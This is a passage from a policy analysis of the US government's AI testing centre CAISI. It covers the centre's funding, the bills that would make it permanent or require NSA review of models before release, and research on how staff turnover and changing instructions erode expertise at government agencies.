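The enacted sums and the House figure for 2027 come from Gates and Szakal. The 2026 request in the table is the 2025 level minus the $325 million that the administration wanted to cut. MeriTalk reported that cut and the House subcommittee's figure for 2026. The Senate figure comes from *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025). The $10 million for each of the first three years comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

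Money for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include its AI work, fell from $857 million to $844 million in 2026. The apparent jump in NIST's total budget that year is misleading because the total includes $663 million that members of Congress directed to particular projects. For 2027, the House draft would cut laboratory funding to $725 million, slightly less than even Trump requested.

CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article that ABC News published. CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer put CAISI's total for 2026 at about $15 million. The loan is an insecure source of income because Congress must keep renewing the fund, and the September stopgap did so only through December, according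 to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

### A maximum for CAISI, a minimum for AI

Congress's explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* shows. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and spend the difference on other AI work without going against the statement.

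Supporters of CAISI sometimes miss this distinction. In April 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST (ARI 2026). Their letter describes the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI. The signatories included universities, a software trade association and the company Workday, so support for the testers extends beyond AI safety groups.

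An explanatory statement also normally has less legal force than the text of a law, but agencies tend to follow one because the committees that wrote it will decide their next budget. NIST does not seem to have withheld money from CAISI. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI's existing budget as $11 million, so NIST may have added a little from other funds.

### The increase Trump requested

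For 2027 the administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget, to $27 million, and to cut NIST's quantum research by 32% and its biotechnology work by 35%. AI was the only research area at NIST for which it sought an increase. The slides by Gates and Szakal give the proposed CAISI budget as $28 million, probably because they include an inflation adjustment of almost $1 million that covers all of NIST's AI work. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists that adjustment separately.

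About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

NIST planned 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. Nearly all the technical posts would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. NIST expected to fill only some of the posts at first, so salaries would account for less than a quarter of the increase in 2027. Much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and running costs.

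The submission also set a target of eight published evaluations of frontier models in fiscal 2027, rising to twelve by 2029, if NIST received the increase. Without it, NIST expected to publish four in 2027. CAISI published four in fiscal 2026, all on Chinese models, but is not known to have published any since fiscal 2027 began. In April, about two months before the pause on published evaluations became public, the administration had asked Congress to pay for more of them.

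White House science adviser Michael Kratsios still supported the increase after the pause. In July he told the House science committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because it had to attract experts who could earn more in industry. The request and his testimony are good evidence that the administration did not want to close CAISI by withholding money. But CAISI cannot hire people with money that has only been requested, and under the stopgap its funding is probably about the same as before.

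### What officials can change without a vote

CAISI's duties rest on Lutnick's announcement and the AI Action Plan, so officials did not need a vote in Congress to change the center. A commerce secretary could also merge it into another part of NIST or close it. Its place in the agency is informal too. The organization charts in NIST's 2027 budget submission show laboratories, administrative offices and the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program, but not CAISI.

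Congress's 2026 spending deal barred agencies from shifting money to eliminate programmes, move offices or cut more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. If CAISI counts as a programme, this would have made it harder to close. But the rules are temporary, because they are tied to yearly funding, and they do not stop officials from renaming CAISI, giving it new instructions or keeping its findings secret.

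### Obernolte's plan for a permanent centre

Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, wants to establish CAISI by law. In January 2026 he told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, when the work had stayed much the same under Biden and Trump. Kratsios agreed that CAISI should have a basis in law. But according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he wanted it to focus on standards, whereas Obernolte stressed evaluating models.

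Obernolte first put the idea into a much larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on testing. It would authorize $300 million for CAISI over three years and let it pay some technical experts more than normal government limits allow, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

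The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors of frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The draft soon met opposition, mostly to other provisions. Democrats, labour groups and AI safety advocates objected that it would override many state AI laws, while some Republicans said its rules could hold back innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but noted that industry groups also opposed it.

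On 18 June, Obernolte introduced the part about CAISI as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Its first sponsors included Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the science committee. The bill would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation CAISI. If Congress passed it now, the new name would replace the "Super Intelligence" name that resulted from Trump's order.

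The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. According to the committee, members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research. Foushee withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization permits spending but provides no money, so appropriators could still give the centre $10 million or nothing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire.

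Obernolte said he withdrew the larger sum because nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. House procedure may also have played a part, as Transformer's sources said a rule stopped the bill from exceeding $20 million. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported an even larger increase but warned against undermining the bill's progress.

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's approval as the latest action, and no floor vote is known. The committee's similar bill of 2024 never became law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Obernolte would have to introduce the bill again.

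There is also no known Senate counterpart. The closest bipartisan proposal there, by Todd Young and Mark Kelly, would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI systems from foreign theft, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. It would not make the testing centre permanent.

### Mandatory review by the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Unlike Trump's June order, it would make testing compulsory. MeriTalk describes how the review would work:

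1. The Commerce Department would write rules for covered models together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially changed, a developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information on its training, safety tests and release plans.
3. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
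4. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The last rule protects companies from open-ended delay, but the review would then depend on the NSA having enough testers. An administration that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving posts empty and letting deadlines pass. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill gives no role to CAISI, the centre that has tested these models since 2024. The review could therefore become permanent while CAISI remained easy to close.

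Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. CAISI is a government body that can already test in classified settings, so his second point supports government testing in general rather than testing by the NSA in particular.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | American AI Security Act |
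|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in law** | The centre's existence, name and main tasks | The centre's existence; a role in licensing auditors; higher pay for some experts | Review before release; NSA access; time limits |
| **Money authorized for the centre** | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $300 million in total, 2027–2029 | None known |
| **Could still change** | Yearly funding, leaders, priorities, developers' cooperation | Yearly funding, leaders, how strictly it licenses auditors | Commerce's rules, the NSA's staffing and advice, CAISSI's future |
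| **Stage** | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 | Discussion draft; no formal introduction known | Before two House committees, November 2026 |

Only the third would give the government a legal right to see an unreleased model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the money in Obernolte's narrower bill, CAISI could do much the same as now, "but maybe a little bit better". CAISI would still have to ask developers for access.

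### The case against fixing it in law

Obernolte has acknowledged one good reason to wait, which is that nobody knows how large the centre should be. If Congress authorizes $20 million a year until 2032, appropriators may treat that amount as normal, even though its own sponsor considers it far too low. The hiring cap carries the same risk. Congress could amend both later, but it has already failed once to pass a bill of this kind.

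What the centre studies also changes faster than laws do. In 2024 the earlier bill described a centre for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The 2026 bill's statement of purpose drops those words, and amendments to the bill cover agents and automated AI research. A detailed law would soon need updating, but a vaguer, longer-lasting one would leave a secretary free to redirect the work, which is much of what supporters want to prevent.

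Congress might also put the centre in the wrong part of government. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to a department that handles energy, defence or foreign affairs, because Commerce's job of promoting business can conflict with finding faults in companies' products. Obernolte's narrower bill would order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether it needs more powers. The study would partly address the concern, but moving the centre later would probably require another law.

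Opponents of regulation worry instead that a permanent testing centre could grow into a regulator. This objection to the narrower bill is weak because access would stay voluntary, but it has some basis, since the bill also orders a study of further powers and the Great American AI Act would have the centre license auditors. The objection applies most directly to the American AI Security Act, which would let the NSA delay a release. The time limits on that delay would still make the power weaker than ordinary licensing, under which a government can withhold approval indefinitely.

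Supporters may also expect too much from a statute, which can keep an organization open without keeping its experts. NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA both have a firm basis in law, but both lost many of their staff under Trump.

Trump proposed to end another NIST programme, the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, in 2027, even though it has had a statutory basis since 1988. The proposal would remove $175 million and 89 posts from the partnership, which helps small manufacturers. Trump also requested more money for CAISI, which has no statutory basis. The House draft kept the partnership's full funding, but its survival depends on continued support in Congress. CAISI has had such support from both parties, but on a much smaller scale.

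The lack of a statute may have helped the testers in 2025, though this is speculative. Lutnick could continue their work under a new name and present it as the administration's own, which would have been harder if a law passed under Biden had required the word "safety" in the centre's name. The lack of a statute also allowed officials to silence the centre later.

Congress can also protect testing capacity without settling the centre's final design. For CISA, Senate appropriators proposed in November to set aside more than $60 million to fill critical posts and to require at least ten regional offices. They could protect CAISI similarly by changing "up to" $10 million to "no less than", or by setting a minimum number of testers. Either minimum would expire with that year's funding, but Congress could correct a badly chosen one the following year.

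## How turnover and changing instructions wear down expertise

Even if Congress required CAISI to employ a minimum number of testers, they might not be good at the work. Experienced people may leave. Those who stay may stop learning skills that their superiors might not let them use, and strong candidates may decide not to apply. If too few skilled people remain to write new tests, the old ones become too easy. Frequent changes of staff and instructions can also make it impossible to compare one year's results with the next.

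Political scientists have studied why officials leave and why they develop expertise, mostly in agencies much older and larger than the AI institutes. They find that a change of president alone drives out few ordinary employees. But insecure jobs and a loss of influence can weaken expertise even among people who stay.

### Why officials become experts

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why some officials become experts and others do not. Much of what an official learns has little value outside the agency, such as how its records system works or the fine points of its policies. The effort of learning it is largely wasted if the job ends early, or if superiors use the knowledge for policies the official dislikes. An official who expects either may not bother to learn.

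In the model, a legislature and one official interact over two periods. In each, the legislature sets a limit D on the official's freedom, and the official picks a policy x between −D and D. The outcome is y = x + ω, where ω is circumstances neither side controls. The legislature wants the outcome to be zero. An official who has invested c in becoming an expert knows ω before choosing x, while anyone else has to guess.

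In Gailmard and Patty's model, some officials, called "zealots", care about policy outcomes and want a different outcome from the one the legislature wants. The rest, called "slackers", care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell the two types apart and cannot pay extra for expertise, so the only reward it can offer is more freedom. After the first period, an official can leave for a better-paid job or try to stay. An official who tries to stay succeeds with probability p, which measures job security.

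Slackers never become experts, because they plan to leave for better pay and gain nothing from good policy. A zealot becomes an expert only if, in simplified notation,

A + p(B − (w − r)) > c.

Here A is the value to the zealot of making better-informed choices now. B is the value of staying on as an expert, with more freedom, instead of handing the work to a replacement. The official could earn w elsewhere and earns r in government, so staying means giving up w − r in pay. Gailmard and Patty assume that c is larger than A, so the benefit from a single period is never enough to justify acquiring expertise.

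Suppose, for example, that A is 6, B is 7, the pay gap is 2 and the cost of learning is 8. The zealot will learn only if the chance of keeping the job is above 40%. If the legislature gives experts less freedom, so that B falls to 3, the left side of the formula is at most 7, and the zealot will not learn even if certain to keep the job.

Officials will therefore invest in expertise only if they have both job security and some control over their work. The model has only two kinds of stable outcome. In one, the legislature gives officials no freedom, nobody learns and everyone leaves after the first period. In the other, experts get more freedom, and the zealots learn the job and stay. Neither outcome includes officials who are both expert and indifferent to policy, the traditional ideal of a neutral civil service.

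Several events described earlier fit this formula. The threat of mass dismissal in early 2025 lowered p for the institute's staff. The June 2026 order and the pause on public reports probably lowered B, because CAISI's testers lost influence over the government's hacking tests and over what the public learned. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would allow higher pay for some experts, which would narrow the gap between w and r.

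Gailmard and Patty's argument fits AI testers imperfectly, partly because testers measure what AI can do and do not make policy. Their discretion is mainly over what to test and how. The argument is also limited to skills that lose at least some value when the official leaves. AI companies will pay well for someone who can draw out a model's full abilities, so a tester has good reason to keep improving at this even in an insecure job. The argument applies better to knowing how to run a test on classified systems, or which specialist at another agency can judge a worrying result.

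If the theory is right, governments should also expect their best testers to have strong views about AI, because those are the people who will accept lower pay. Politicians may distrust them for those views. The reported objection to Collin Burns was instead that he had worked at Anthropic, which could also discourage many of the same people. But committed officials have more reason to stay when few others share their commitment, because they cannot count on a replacement to do the job well.

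### What happens to federal staff after elections

The political scientist Mark Richardson examined part of this theory in a 2019 article in *The Journal of Politics*, using his own survey of federal executives. Executives whose policy views differed from those of political appointees were more likely to think their agency was politicized. Those who thought so were more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build policy expertise.

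This is the most direct evidence that people may stay in their jobs but stop learning. It is only a correlation, and executives who were already unhappy may have been quicker to call their agency politicized. Executives also deal with political appointees more often than most technical staff do, so the effect on testers could be weaker.

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) studied actual departures, using the personnel records of about 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011. It left out political appointees, the military departments and classified roles. It compared departures in each president's first year with those in other years, adjusting for age, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

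Of the roughly 7,000 career senior executives, 9.3% left in a president's first year, compared with 7.7% in other years, a difference of about 110 departures. Departures among lower-ranking employees hardly changed. In the three grades just below the senior executives, slightly fewer people left than usual, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions. This drop is 0.4 percentage points in the paper's text and 0.1 in its main table.

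Bolton and colleagues also found that senior executives were more likely to leave when their agency's mission, which experts had rated as liberal or conservative, clashed with the president's politics. This effect peaked in the third year of a presidency. Executives were less likely to leave when the president devoted more of the State of the Union address to their agency's subject. Over three years, an estimated 20% of senior executives left under the most favourable conditions and 26% under the least favourable.

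*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. It found no political cycle in departures from the civil service, although political appointees came and went with presidents. This is broadly compatible with the earlier study, which found an increase in departures mainly among a small group at the top. But procurement officers performed worse when their politics differed from those of their leaders, so staying in a job does not guarantee the same quality of work.

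The 2025 cuts were much larger than these studies would predict from an election alone. On average, 6.2% of the employees in Bolton and colleagues' records left each year, while by Zhang's figures NIST lost roughly a fifth of its staff in 2025. The older studies mostly describe people deciding whether to stay under a new president, without the mass dismissals, buyouts and hiring freeze of 2025, so the stability they found is a poor guide to what happened at NIST.

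Vacancies at the top can also do harm. In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on U.S. Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) found that federal executives rated agencies' performance lower where posts requiring Senate confirmation were vacant. NIST's directorship, long vacant before Raman took over, is such a post. The finding is less relevant to CAISI's directorship, which the Commerce Department fills on its own.

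### How departures affect a team of 20

The departure rate matters even if a team replaces everyone who leaves. In a team of 20 testers, for example, each recruit might start as soon as someone leaves but need nine months to become productive. These numbers are invented and do not describe either institute.

| Situation | People leaving in a year | Recruits still learning | Productive staff |
|---|---|---|---|
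| 15% leave each year | 3 | About 2 | About 18 |
| 40% leave each year | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 40% leave during a one-year hiring freeze | 8 | None | 12 at the end of the year |

In the first two rows, the number of recruits still learning is the number of leavers per year multiplied by three-quarters of a year. All 20 posts are full in both teams, so a headcount would not show the difference between them.

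The damage from the freeze continues after it ends. Suppose the team fills all eight vacancies on the first day after the freeze. The recruits need nine months to become productive, and in that time another 30% of the 12 productive people leave. The team falls to about eight productive people just before the recruits are ready, then recovers to 14. An agency that measured the effect of a freeze on the day it ended would therefore underestimate it.

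High turnover also leaves fewer people who remember earlier work. If long-serving staff leave at the same rate as newcomers, about 14 of the original 20 remain after two years at the lower departure rate, and about seven at the higher one.

The illustration leaves out some costs. Experienced staff have to spend time training recruits instead of testing. Hiring also takes time. If each post stood empty for three months, the team that loses 40% a year would have about 13 productive people even without a freeze. Some departures also do more damage than others, and one can stop a line of research if the person who leaves is the only one who knows how to run a particular biology test.

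### Tests without the people who wrote them

A team that has lost the people who write its test tasks can keep running an old set of tests and publishing scores, even when the tasks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. The loss of expertise may therefore go unnoticed for a while.

Changes in method make results harder to compare. Better tools can raise a model's score, as they did for Claude in biology in 2024. If a new team adopted such tools without recording the change, readers would think the model itself had improved. To compare results across years, testers need to know the exact prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of computing power behind each earlier score. Open-source software such as UK AISI's Inspect can record much of this information, but new staff still have to understand why their predecessors made those choices.

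The statistical method CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 does not solve this problem. In its formula, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves those chances unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero point. Testers can place two years' results on one scale only if the two sets of tests share some tasks or models. A new team that replaces every task therefore has to run some older models again, which may be impossible if the developers have withdrawn them.

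New instructions can interrupt a series of results even when the staff stay. CAISI's public reports no longer cover political censorship, so readers cannot tell from them whether newer Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives more or less often than earlier ones. CAISI may have continued the measurements privately.

### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

The United States has closed a technical body of this size before, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972 because lawmakers felt they depended too heavily on the president's agencies for scientific advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects from energy to national security.

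In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment as part of a drive to shrink the government. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* calls the closure a "political gesture" and puts the office's budget at under $25 million. Critics said the office was slow and sometimes biased, and above all that it duplicated the work of other bodies. They argued that Congress's auditors, its research service, the National Academies or universities could do its work.

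The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. It had 143 full-time staff (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reports 200 jobs, which may include temporary staff and contractors. Congress saved $22 million a year but lost a team that had learned how to turn technical research into advice that lawmakers could use.

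The office's reports are still available in the Federation of American Scientists' *OTA Archive*, which lists them by year from 1974 to 1996. Congress withdrew the office's funding but did not repeal the law that created it, so the office could reopen without a new law. Congress would still have to pay for new staff and re-establish the two boards that oversaw and advised the office.

Congress had not reopened the office by April 2020. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, tried to revive it for ten years. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out.

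Congress instead built up a similar service inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year. The old office had averaged more than 30 documents a year, although many were shorter than a full assessment. GAO set up a dedicated science and technology office only in 2019, 24 years after the closure, and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Experts disagreed about whether GAO's work was as good as that of the office it partly replaced.

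The comparison with CAISI has limits. CAISI is still open, and the administration has asked for more money for it. Another agency could also take over some of its work more easily, since the National Security Agency already knows a great deal about hacking. But the gap would do more harm in AI testing, because an evaluation of a frontier model can be out of date within months, while a good report on energy policy may be useful for years. A testing body that took even two years to rebuild would miss several generations of models.

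### When turnover and new instructions help

Some turnover is good for a testing body. AI companies change their methods quickly, so someone who recently left one may know things about training a model that a tester with five years in government does not. Testers who return to industry bring back what they learned in government, which may help their companies cooperate with the testers who remain.

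Experienced newcomers may also need much less than nine months to become productive. If they needed three, the imaginary team that loses 40% of its staff each year would have 18 productive people, as many as the team that loses 15% and takes nine months to train each recruit. So the harm from turnover depends on how much of the job a newcomer already knows. Someone from an AI company can probably design a hard programming task almost at once, but may need much longer to get a security clearance and learn whom to trust in other agencies.

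Turnover brings in fresh knowledge from industry only if newcomers keep arriving. The need for that knowledge is a good reason to hire often and to use fixed-term posts with staggered end dates. It does not justify dismissing many people at once or freezing recruitment, because a team then loses its older knowledge without gaining anything newer. Even the most up-to-date newcomers learn faster if some of their predecessors are still there to explain the records, the tools and the agreements with developers.

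Tests go out of date quickly, which also weakens the case for preserving everything. A hacking task that every leading model can solve isn't worth maintaining, and an old suite can keep staff focused on outdated questions. A new team may be more willing to discard it. But frequent replacement makes a testing body depend even more on people who can write new tests. The body also needs to keep a few old tasks, or scores for a few old models, so that it can compare results over time.

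New political leaders can also clarify a vague mandate. A small body cannot test for every possible harm, and staff who are told to concentrate on hacking and biological weapons know which skills to learn. Britain gave its institute this kind of direction when it turned to security in 2025, without ending the institute's research on human control of AI. New staff may also suit new priorities better. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this, along with growing trust between career officials and appointees, partly explains why departures from agencies at odds with the president decline later in a presidency.

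A new mandate has this effect only if it lasts long enough for staff to act on it. CAISI's testers received a new list of tasks in June 2025 and a much longer one seven weeks later. Within a year, they had lost the lead on hacking tests. A tester who had spent that year learning to measure political censorship in Chinese models might no longer have had much use for the skill.
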